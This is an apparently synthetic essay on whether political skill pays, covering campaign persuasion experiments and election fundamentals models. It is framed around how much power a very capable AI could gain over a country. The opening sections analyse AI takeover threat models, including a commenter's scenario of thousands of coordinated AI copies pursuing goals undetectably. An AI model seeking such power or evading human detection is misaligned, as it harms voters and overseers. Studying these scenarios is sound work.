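# Does political skill pay? Small persuasion effects, predictable elections and the limits on a strategic AI

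## The claim that political skill buys little

Political skill is the ability to get political results that an average actor with the same money, office and circumstances would not get. A campaign manager has it if she wins seats that other managers would have lost with the same candidate and budget, and so does a party leader who holds together a coalition that would have split under somebody else. The value of this skill matters to anyone who runs for office, and it also affects how much political influence a very capable AI system could gain over a country if it sought to. Some people think such a system would not get far. In experiments, campaign contact and advertising shift few votes, and models based on the economy and party loyalty forecast many elections well, so a cleverer campaigner seems to have little left to win.

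The dispute is about the *returns to skill*, meaning how much more an actor achieves for each step up in skill. Imagine five campaign managers, ranked from worst to best, who each run the same race. If they would win 49.8%, 49.9%, 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the vote, returns are flat, because the best manager beats the worst by only 0.4 percentage points (pp; a move from 48% to 49% is 1 pp). If they would win 44%, 47%, 50%, 53% and 56%, returns are steep. If they would win 40%, 48%, 50%, 50.2% and 50.3%, the worst manager does far worse than a competent one, but the best does barely better. People who speak of "diminishing returns" to intelligence in politics usually mean this last pattern. An AI more capable than any human would be above the range of human skill, where nobody has any observations.

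Much of the evidence on campaigns consists of *persuasion effects*, the changes in attitude or vote choice that a message causes. Researchers measure these effects against people who did not receive the message, because a voter who warms to a candidate after seeing an advertisement might have done so anyway. In a *field experiment*, researchers randomize people in their ordinary lives. For example, canvassers knock on a random selection of doors, and researchers compare the people there with those at the other doors. In a *survey experiment*, researchers recruit participants and ask or pay them to take in the message, so almost everyone in the treated group at least sees it, which a real campaign can't count on. The *fundamentals* are the conditions largely outside a campaign's control, mainly the economy, party loyalty, the incumbent's approval and time in office.

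### The argument in four premises

Different writers rely on different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Campaigns barely change votes.
2. Fundamentals predict results, and forecasters can do well while knowing nothing about who ran the better campaign.
3. So differences in skill matter little. If campaigning moves few votes and conditions settle most of the outcome, a brilliant campaign cannot do much better than an ordinary one.
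4. The limit lies in voters and circumstances. It does not lie in the campaigner's mind, so it would bind an AI too.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on how intelligent AI will become. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, because careful play is enough to guarantee a draw. If elections are like that, even an extremely intelligent AI would gain little from political skill.

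Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, but premise 3 is an inference that can conflate the average effect of campaigning with the difference skill makes and the power a winner gains.

The average effect of campaigning does not by itself measure the returns to skill. If half of campaigns gain 3 percentage points by their efforts and the other half lose 3 points by blundering, the average effect is zero, even though a good campaign beats a bad one by 6 points. The average can also be large when skill makes no difference, as it would be if every campaign gained exactly 5 points whoever ran it.

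A defender of premise 3 could reply that a small average does limit the spread if campaigns never do harm. For example, if the average gain is 0.5 pp and no campaign has a negative effect, at most one campaign in ten can gain 5 pp or more. The inference therefore has some force, but only if blunders are rare or do little damage, and if the experiments included some very good campaigns.

How much power a winner gains is a separate question. Most offices are all or nothing, so in a tied race a fraction of a point decides who wins. The expected gain from a little extra skill is the change in the chance of winning multiplied by the power of the office, and that power can be enormous even when the change is small. Skill may also affect how much the holder gets out of the office, which experiments on voters don't measure. It is also disputed whether rivals have already used up the easy routes to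 power, as traders buy up underpriced shares.

### Why the limit might bind an AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended something close to premise 4 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but doubt that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Machines far surpassed people at chess because human limitations, especially speed, matter so much there. In many other tasks, they think, people already perform close to the limit, and most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the phenomenon itself. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events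 such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction covers only persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion require too little sacrifice. In one set of tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people give to charity anyway. The complaint is fair if the worry is an AI that talks a guard into handing over his keys, but changing a vote is closer to what the tests measured. A voter gives up almost nothing by switching, since a single ballot hardly ever decides a result, so the prediction could be entirely right and AI might still be able to sway elections. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had called imminent,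 has not materialized. That is some evidence that such manipulation is hard, but it also reflects how hard anyone has tried.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion from the unpredictability of the world. Their essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, dates from a time when GPT-3 was a leading example of what AI could do, and they offer its claims as more likely true than false. They expect steep returns to intelligence in work that others can judge on its own merits as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, but diminishing returns in long-term strategy. A plan that unfolds over years depends on many people who are hard to predict, and errors compound. Past some horizon, they argue, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb that takes only modest skill to use. They add that an AI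 with long-term plans of its own would face humans who also have AI tools, so it should be compared with them rather than with unaided humans. In politics, that would mean comparing two campaigns with much the same software.

On manipulation, as opposed to strategy, Barak and Edelman offer little more than an analogy. They say that being smarter barely helps when you try to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. That is a fair point about talking, but people don't control dogs by talking to them. People decide where a dog lives, what it eats and whether it breeds, and they gained that control largely by being cleverer than dogs. The example therefore supports a limit on persuasion but gives little support for a limit on power.

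The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects this whole style of argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will be moot. This is not enough to answer premise 4, because if the limit lies in the voters, a better campaigner does not remove it. A reply would have to show that voters are easier to persuade than human campaigners have found, or that there is some way around them.

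### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a related conclusion without citing any campaign experiments. He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this definition makes Donald Trump the most intelligent man alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means something like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of it. He suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, but he gives no figures.

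Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how the nation does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and he does not expect one AI to outthink everybody.

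Patel's argument is narrower than the four-premise argument. He grants that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that training a system to be very good at coding and similar work does little to give it those skills. This could be true even if the returns to political skill are steep, because today's training may be aimed at something else. His remark about Trump's authority explains what a president has once in office, but not why Trump got there and his rivals did not. If political skill matters at all, it should help explain that difference.

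Patel's observation about the people at the top is also weaker evidence than it seems. One reader commented under Patel's essay that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and appetite for risk also matter. The same reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Suppose power and abstract reasoning both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which is substantial for human traits. People four standard deviations above average in power would then be, on average, two standard deviations above average in reasoning. In a country of 300 million, nearly seven million people would reason better than that. Physicists would not be running the world, as Patel observes, but intelligence would still considerably help anyone who wanted to.

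In a longer reply to the copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects to comparing an AI with a single clever person. Among humans, the people who plan well are usually not the people who can direct others, so power goes to whoever is best placed to coordinate the rest. The number of copies of an AI depends only on how much computing power is available. Thousands of near-identical copies could pursue one set of goals together, and each could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. The commenter concludes that such a group could find ways to get what it wants that humans would struggle to prevent or even detect.

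Patel's own evidence supports this reply more than it weakens it. If intelligence is useful mainly at the level of groups, then a system that can be a group from the start has what Trevithick lacked. But the reply does not address premise 4. Thousands of copies would add labour and coordination without making a voter more willing to change his mind when one of them talks to him. They could hold far more conversations than any human campaign, but whether that makes up for the small effect of each conversation depends on numbers the reply does not provide. The reply also assumes that the copies stay in agreement and that somebody lets them run.

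### A request for numbers

*Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question posted on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests ways to measure how much an agent's control over the world depends on its intelligence. According to the post, most arguments that AI threatens human survival assume that this control rises rapidly with intelligence. If it did not, the post argues, safety would be easy, since people would only have to stay more numerous and physically stronger than the machines. Its author had never seen anyone try to quantify the relationship. For hacking, the post suggests looking at how the number of security flaws that researchers discover varies with their intelligence. For manipulation, it suggests comparing how intelligence, height and good looks are distributed among highly effective politicians and media personalities. The author admits that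 this approach would require substantial assumptions and that it ignores the problem of defining intelligence beyond the human range.

The question is a good one, but the proposed method is flawed because a profile of successful politicians reflects who went into politics as well as what helped them win. Suppose the cleverest people mostly prefer medicine. Politicians will then look unremarkable on average, even if every extra point of intelligence helps those who do stand. Measuring that benefit requires comparing the winners with the candidates who lost.

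Intelligence is also only part of political skill. A commenter on the post who had met several national politicians reported that all of them, even those who seem dull on television, were far more charismatic in person than expected. The commenter took this as a hint that most are probably not exceptionally clever as well, since few people have two rare gifts. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, politics selects strongly for charisma, which is part of political skill. That would count against premise 3, because such strong selection would be surprising if skill hardly mattered.

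Barak and Edelman reproduce something close to the data the post asks for, using average cognitive scores from Swedish men's army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled by occupation. Members of parliament score about 0.7 of a standard deviation above the average and mayors about 0.6, against 1.2 for doctors and 1.0 for economists. Parliamentarians nevertheless earn more than doctors. Barak and Edelman take the table as a sign that societies do not pick their leaders for intellect. But the same table shows that within one line of work, the bigger jobs go to higher scorers. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees score 0.4 above average, those with 25 to 249 employees 0.6, and those with 250 or more 0.85. Members of parliament also score higher than mayors, but only slightly. Measuring the returns to political skill would require comparing winners with losers who had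 the same party, money and district, and these averages don't do that.

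## How far campaign contact and advertising move votes

The view that campaigns barely change votes, which political scientists call "minimal effects," is older than the experiments people now cite for it. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same people in Erie County, Ohio, during the race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Few residents changed sides, and the campaign mostly gave people reasons to vote as their party and background already inclined them to. Twenty years later Joseph Klapper reviewed the research on mass media and concluded that the media usually reinforce what their audience believes and rarely convert anyone.

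Critics reasonably replied that both parties campaign, so each side's efforts might move votes but offset the other's in the result (*cancellation*). By the 2010s, nearly every review of the field treated the view that campaigns have minimal effects as refuted. Kalla and Broockman (2017) revived it in a stronger form in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They argue that when a Republican runs against a Democrat, the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate is zero, which would leave no effects for cancellation to hide.

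### Forty-nine field experiments

The political scientists Kalla and Broockman began with 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising in American elections. Most were field experiments, and the rest used similar comparisons. Contact in the last two months of a general election had an average persuasion effect of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. So a campaign has to contact about 800 voters to change one vote, or about 175 on the most optimistic reading. The effect isn't small because opposing campaigns offset each other, since the other party doesn't know which voters the researchers left alone and so can't aim its reply only at those who were contacted.

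The interval is this narrow largely because of one study, a mail experiment by the political scientist Alan Gerber. Judging by the intervals Kalla and Broockman report for each estimate, that experiment carries nearly three-quarters of the weight in the average. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 pp and the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.2. An effect in that range would still be small, but the other studies don't rule out an effect of 1 pp per person contacted, which would matter to a campaign that can contact most of a district.

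The evidence on personal contact was especially thin. Eight earlier studies of canvassing and phone calls close to an election found an average effect of −2 pp, with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Face-to-face conversation raises turnout more than any other form of contact, so it might be expected to persuade best too. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. They randomized seven and, in the other two, compared how opinions changed over time among voters whom Working America did and did not reach.

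The randomized studies all followed much the same design. Working America first invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they wouldn't connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had answered, using either a persuasive script or a placebo script. Both scripts opened identically, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had come to the door. Canvassers using the persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then went through the candidates' records on it. Follow-up surveys measured whom the voters supported.

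In the experiments that measured support within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was about −0.25 percentage points (pp), give or take 2 pp. Across all the studies of late personal contact, the pooled effect is 0.58 pp (interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, television and other impersonal contact, it is 0.28 pp (interval −0.27 to 0.83).

The canvassers persuaded hardly anyone in a late partisan contest, but poor canvassing probably doesn't explain this, because they were good by the standards of the trade. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly 2 pp, 43% more than expected from earlier turnout experiments.

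### Where contact did move votes

Results look different when the ballot carries no party labels. In the ballot-measure campaigns that Kalla and Broockman collected, contact moved votes by 3.2 pp on average, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Their average for primaries is higher, at 4.5 pp, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the effect is less certain than they imply by calling it clearly significant. In Philadelphia the effect still seemed to be about 9 pp in the last week of the campaign, though that estimate is also imprecise. Primaries matter a good deal for the value of political skill because in a safe seat the primary effectively picks the officeholder. Kalla and Broockman also suggest that interest groups may find it easier to threaten politicians in primaries than in general elections.

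Contact long before a general election also works, but the effect fades. In four campaigns, researchers measured the effect of early contact twice, and in three of these they also tested similar contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
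| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Rick Perry for governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate race 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television result is the most striking because the effect disappeared within a week. The Washington result is weak evidence of decay because the later measurement is so imprecise that the original effect could have fully persisted. Early contact sometimes has no effect even at first. A canvass for the Ohio Senate race in May and June 2016 had no visible effect, and the August canvass that moved votes in the Senate race did not move them in the presidential race.

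Kalla and Broockman found three possible exceptions to the rule close to a general election, all involving an unusual candidate and an unusually expensive search for persuadable voters. In Oregon in 2008, many pro-choice voters did not realize that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. An abortion-rights group surveyed voters and mailed the correction only to those who called themselves pro-choice, which moved their votes by 3.9 pp. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the Democrat and white voters moved away from him, so the organization took many white voters off its lists. In Ohio, after Working America used an experiment to find the more responsive voters, its canvassing appeared to move the presidential vote by 2.75 pp,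 with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, and a few like these would turn up by chance among so many estimates.

*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman's brief for campaigners, puts more emphasis on targeting. It reports that in one state, using experiments to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than using polls, experience and intuition. In another state, the gain was 9.3 votes per 100 in a Senate race. These would be large effects, but the brief gives no margin of error for them. The research paper's four estimates of the effect of the retargeted canvassing, for two races in each of two states, average only about 0.9 pp, with a standard error of about 1 pp. The evidence for targeting is therefore promising but not conclusive. If the gains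 are real, an average over ordinary campaigns would miss this return to skill, because most campaigns have neither the money nor the expertise to run such experiments.

### One more advertisement

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television, where American campaigns spend most of their money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck partly filled this gap with survey experiments in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks between March 2016 and election day, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 members of the polling firm YouGov's panel and divided them at random. Some watched one or two real presidential advertisements, the rest watched one for car insurance, and everyone then answered a short survey. In all, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

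The average advertisement moved the target candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Respondents had just watched the advertisement, and in the surveys that asked, over 90% reported having seen a campaign advertisement, so inattention can't explain much of why the effects were so small.

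Coppock and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the small average effect hides large effects under the right conditions, as many theories of persuasion suppose. They compared attacks with positive advertisements, candidates with outside groups as sponsors, Democrats with Republicans and independents, battleground states with the rest, primaries with the general election, and early weeks with late ones. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, the effect on vote choice fell by about 0.9 pp a month as the election approached. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no similar pattern. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was 0.07 points on favourability and 2 pp on vote choice.

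That is good evidence against very large hidden effects, but weaker evidence that every advertisement does about the same. A spread of 2 pp around an average of 0.7 could matter to a campaign choosing which advertisement to run. Later *Errata* on Coppock's website correct one of the tests for uniform effects on vote choice across groups of voters. The published p-value was 0.96, which would mean the groups looked very similar. The correct value is 0.0961, so differences at least this large would arise only about one time in ten if the effects were the same. According to the *Errata*, none of the corrections changes a conclusion, and that is true by the usual 5% threshold, but a result that narrowly misses the threshold is weak evidence that the effects are uniform.

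Kalla and Broockman expect persuasion to be easier in primaries, where voters can't rely on a party label. But Coppock and his colleagues found, if anything, larger effects on favourability in the general election, although the difference could be due to chance. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested properly, is that advertisements for a presidential candidate carry an obvious party label even during the primaries, at least when the survey asks about the general election.

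### Why voters are hard to move

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into steps. In the first two, a voter has to *receive* a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then *accept* it. People who follow politics closely tend to receive almost every message, but they know enough to recognize and reject those that clash with their party. People who ignore politics might accept more, but few messages reach them. If, for example, the first group receives 80% of messages and accepts 5% of those, while the second receives 10% and accepts 40%, each group accepts only 4% of all messages.

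Canvassers speak to voters in person, and Kalla and Broockman say they can be confident that the voters in their own studies received the message. A survey in their *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact* makes this less certain. On election day, only 38% of the people Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person contact from a campaign, compared with 24% of those it had not canvassed. People can forget a visit within weeks and still have taken in the argument. Even so, most of those canvassed did not recall a conversation, and a more striking one might have more effect.

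Party labels affect the second step, acceptance. Most Americans use the label to decide whom to support, and fewer voters than in the past hold views that incline them towards the other party. A Republican who learns one more fact about the Republican candidate's policies will probably agree with those policies. Voters also know a good deal by October, because news outlets have been repeating the main facts for weeks. Someone who has not retained those facts by then is unlikely to do so because of a leaflet.

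Competition explains the decay. A message can work by getting a voter to think about a subject, without telling her anything new. In June, a mailer about health care may do this with little competition. By October, both parties and the news have got her thinking about other subjects too, and the mailer's advantage disappears.

A cleverer campaigner's better arguments will not help much if voters resist persuasion out of loyalty. But if voters resist because they already know what the campaign is telling them, a campaign with something new to say could persuade them. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate the two explanations during the 2020 presidential election. In four survey experiments, they showed 291 messages for or against Joe Biden or Donald Trump to samples totalling 113,742 people. Voters knew less about Biden than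 about Trump, who had been in the news every day for four years. If existing knowledge limits persuasion, messages about Biden should work better.

In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Kalla said that messages about Biden shifted the margin between the candidates by about four points, while messages about Trump shifted it by about one and a half. Pro-Biden messages also won over some Republicans, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. Specific messages were more persuasive than vague ones. The most persuasive pro-Biden message described what he had done about Ebola as vice president and what he proposed to do about the coronavirus.

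This is roughly the pattern we would expect from people who update sensibly on evidence. Imagine a voter whose opinion of a candidate is the average of everything she has heard, with equal weight on each item. If she has heard four things about Biden and 49 about Trump, the next item makes up a fifth of her opinion of Biden but only a fiftieth of her opinion of Trump, even though she takes in both. Broockman and Kalla do not claim that information explains everything, but their results count against the idea that partisans simply ignore inconvenient facts. Party loyalty can itself be partly a summary of what voters have learned about the parties.

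For premise 4, this means that persuasion is limited partly by the supply of relevant facts that voters haven't heard. An AI that only phrased the familiar points better would face the same limit as a human campaign, but one that was better at finding out which facts particular voters lacked might not, at least with little-known candidates.

Kalla warns against taking the size of these effects literally, since people said how they would vote moments after reading a message. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue more generally, in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, that studies that isolate one element of a campaign from the noise around it probably overstate its effect in the field. The ranking of the messages is more trustworthy than the four-point estimate.

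### From one contact to a whole campaign

Most of these experiments measure the effect of one more contact on someone who is already hearing from both sides. A campaign contacts people many times, and small effects can add up. If each of 20 contacts moves the vote by 0.1 pp and none of the effect fades, the total is 2 pp. No experiment so far could detect an effect of 0.1 pp. To do so reliably, researchers would need nearly eight million voters, unless they had other information that predicted each person's vote. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the total could be large enough to change a reasonable number of elections, and they suggest that a party could measure it by randomizing entire strategies across districts. But The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* points out that no candidate will willingly stop advertising to serve as a control group.

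Whether the effects add up depends on whether later contacts work as well as earlier ones. Coppock and his colleagues found that advertisements were about as effective in battleground states as in other states, although people in battleground states had already seen far more of them. They took this as a sign that returns may not diminish quickly. The finding holds for favourability, but the estimated effect on vote choice is 1.7 percentage points lower in battleground states than elsewhere. That difference narrowly misses statistical significance but is more than twice the average effect, so the data are compatible with either steady or diminishing returns.

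Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, measured the effect of political advertisements by removing them. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 election. For a random subset, Meta replaced all political advertisements with non-political ones for the last six weeks of the campaign. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on votes, turnout, favourability towards Trump, political knowledge, polarization, donations or trust in the election. In a separate group, Meta removed only advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data. Trump's vote appeared to rise slightly in that group, but the researchers attribute this to chance, because removing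 all political advertisements had no such effect.

This experiment is the best evidence there is on a whole stream of online advertising, and its result is less discouraging for a campaign manager than it sounds. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the data rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, or about $33 per vote at that upper limit. They compare this with an earlier estimate of about $170 per vote for television. Online advertising could therefore have been five times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting an effect. The true effect may well be close to zero, but the experiment can't establish that.

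The advertisements were also not mainly meant to change minds. Of the presidential ones, 46% asked for donations and only 26% aimed to persuade. Democrats mostly saw Democratic advertisements and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. The experiment therefore measured the effect of what campaigns chose to do in 2020, and an equally large effort to win over undecided voters might have had a different result. A smaller field experiment tested persuasion directly. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized digital advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times and again found a small effect, this time on precincts' Democratic vote share.

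Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups, as seems to have happened with the North Carolina flyers. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that recent social media studies of average effects often neglect the groups that campaigns target, and points out that a large field experiment with no average effect on turnout did find effects in specific groups. The objection is right in principle, but Allcott and colleagues looked for such differences by party and among undecided voters, Black and Hispanic voters, and people likely to see the most advertisements. Apart from how much people engaged with political content on the platform, they found nothing significant. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect among independents either, although their interval for voters who lean to neither party, −5.4 to 14.0 pp, is too wide to rule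 out much.

None of these experiments varied the candidate. A politician can change an unpopular position, reveal something damaging about an opponent or get the news to cover a subject that helps her, and Kalla and Broockman stress that their estimate of zero does not apply to any of this. Premise 1 should therefore claim only that one more late contact of the usual kind changes very few votes in a partisan American general election, for which there is good evidence. Natural experiments on unequal advertising are more useful for judging whether the same is true of a whole campaign.

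### Getting supporters to vote

A campaign can also gain votes by turning out supporters who would otherwise have stayed home. The evidence that contact can raise turnout is much stronger than the evidence that it persuades. Field experiments find clear increases in turnout even in competitive elections, though the increases are smaller there, especially in presidential years.

Persuading a voter to switch sides adds one vote and takes one from the opponent, whereas mobilizing a new voter adds one at most. Kalla and Broockman nevertheless estimate that the North Carolina canvassers gained more by mobilizing supporters than they would have by persuading. With a turnout effect of nearly 2 pp, 100 conversations with people certain to support the candidate yield almost two votes. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for late persuasion, 0.58 pp, yields about 1.2 net votes per 100 conversations,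 with an interval from a loss of one vote to a gain of more than three. Mobilizing is therefore safer but not obviously better, and a campaign can run out of supporters to mobilize.

Research on turnout mail suggests that a campaign method can show no effect in early experiments and still work with a better message. In 1998 Gerber and the political scientist Donald Green ran an experiment in New Haven and, according to Kalla, found that mail had essentially no effect on turnout. Researchers later tried letters that used social pressure, which play on people's wish to be seen doing their duty, and found that mail could be a very cost-effective way to get people to vote.

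Kalla thinks something similar could happen with persuasion, though he expects it to be harder because party loyalty is such a strong cue. One encouraging precedent is his 2016 study with Broockman, which reported that door-to-door conversations had lastingly reduced prejudice against transgender people, even though one might have expected such attitudes to be hard to change. Nobody has yet shown that a conversation can similarly change a voter's choice between a Democrat and a Republican in the last weeks of a campaign.

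## How well the economy and party loyalty predict elections

Premise 2 is about whole elections rather than single messages. Political scientists forecast presidential results months ahead with equations that use no information about either campaign, and the best-known equations usually predict the popular vote to within two or three percentage points.

### A forecast from three numbers

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz has one of the simplest equations, which he calls the "time for change" model. Abramowitz (2012) gives it as:

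V = 47.3 + 0.107A + 0.541G + 4.4T

V is the predicted share of Democratic and Republican votes won by the president's party. A is the president's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) in Gallup's final June poll. G is the economy's annualized growth rate, after inflation, in the second quarter of the election year. T is 1 if a first-term president is running again and 0 otherwise. Abramowitz got the four numbers from a regression, which finds the weights that best fit past results, here those of the 16 presidential elections from 1948 to 2008. Ten more points of net approval add about one percentage point to the predicted vote, one more point of growth adds about half a point, and a first-term president running again adds more than four points.

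In the summer of 2016, Barack Obama's net approval was +6 and the economy was growing at 1.2% a year. Hillary Clinton was seeking a third Democratic term in a row, so T was 0:

47.3 + (0.107 × 6) + (0.541 × 1.2) + 0 = 48.6

Abramowitz (2016) refitted the equation with the 2012 result included and published the same forecast, 48.6% for Clinton and 51.4% for Donald Trump. Clinton won 51.1%, so the forecast was off by 2.5 points and wrong about who would win the popular vote. It was right about who would become president, because Trump won the Electoral College, which adds up results state by state.

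PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* describes a model by the Yale economist Ray Fair that uses no polling, not even presidential approval. It relies on growth and inflation, and adds an advantage for incumbents, a penalty after two terms and a slight lean towards the Republicans. Douglas Hibbs's "bread and peace" model uses only two variables: the growth of real disposable income per person over the whole presidential term, with more weight on recent quarters, and the number of American military deaths in wars that the United States entered unprovoked.

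### Why polls swing when results are predictable

Polls move a lot before November, which is odd if the result can be predicted in the summer. Voters who change their minds so easily should be hard to forecast. Gelman and King note in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one stage of the 1988 campaign and lost by 8. Walter Mondale led by 4 points in 1984 and lost in a landslide.

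The statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King had set out this puzzle a year earlier in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable* (1993). They proposed that the early polls are the odd part. Early in the race, people answer pollsters with whatever information they have. Johnston and Lachance, who call the paper the charter statement for current thinking about campaigns, note that this information is often partial. A lifelong Democrat might say in July that she prefers the Republican because she has just watched his convention and knows little about her own party's nominee. By November she has learned where both candidates stand, and she votes as her interests and party loyalty would have suggested all along.

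A forecaster can sometimes predict which way the polls will move because survey respondents gain nothing by working out in July how they will feel in November. A share price, by contrast, already reflects expected news, because traders profit from anticipating it. Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012) recalls that when Dukakis was 10 points ahead, informed experts were still fairly sure that George Bush would win.

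Gelman and King's account also fits the experiments in which early canvassing and television advertisements swayed voters but lost their effect before election day. Campaigns still matter in this account, because voters learn from them and from the news which candidate fits their loyalties. The forecasts may therefore depend on both sides informing voters well. Some of the swings in the polls may reflect changes in who responds, which depends partly on enthusiasm, rather than voters changing their minds.

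The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien studied how voters' preferences settle over the election year. Polls in the first months reveal little about the result. They become more informative as the parties choose their nominees. The summer conventions move the polls again, and much of that movement lasts. By the autumn most voters have made up their minds, and the polls shift much less. In a 2014 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), Erikson and Wlezien divide the fundamentals behind this process into internal and external ones. The internal fundamentals are voters' long-term dispositions, such as party loyalty and ideology, which guide more of their choices as the campaign goes on. The external fundamentals are short-term forces unique to the campaign, including the economy.

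That definition of external fundamentals is broad. If a nominee takes a popular position in the spring and gains an advantage that lasts until November, that advantage could count as an external fundamental even though a skilled politician created it. So even if fundamentals decide elections in Erikson and Wlezien's sense, political skill could still help decide them.

### The forecasts against the results

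The table shows how Abramowitz's model did in four elections. The forecasts and results are shares of the major-party vote for the president's party, and the last column shows the error from guessing 50%.

| Election | Candidate of the president's party | Forecast | Result | Error (pp) | Error of guessing 50% (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Al Gore | 53.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | Hillary Clinton | 48.6 | 51.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
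| 2020 | Donald Trump | none | 47.7 | – | 2.3 |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris | 51.3 | 49.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The figure for 2000 comes from a later test in which Abramowitz predicted each election from 1988 to 2012 with the model fitted only to earlier elections. The average error was 2.2 points.

The Time for Change model has no forecast for 2020 because of the pandemic. Abramowitz (2024) explains in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election* that the economy shrank at an annualized rate of more than 30% in the second quarter, and he did not expect voters to blame Trump for that as they would in normal times. The 2012 equation would have taken 16 points off Trump's vote for the economy alone, leaving him with less than 36%. Leaving the year out was sensible, but it means somebody has to judge when the equation applies. Enns, Colner and colleagues, in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024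 Election*, use a model based on presidential approval and economic conditions in each state. It performed much better in 2020, correctly forecasting Joe Biden's victory and the outcome in every state except Georgia.

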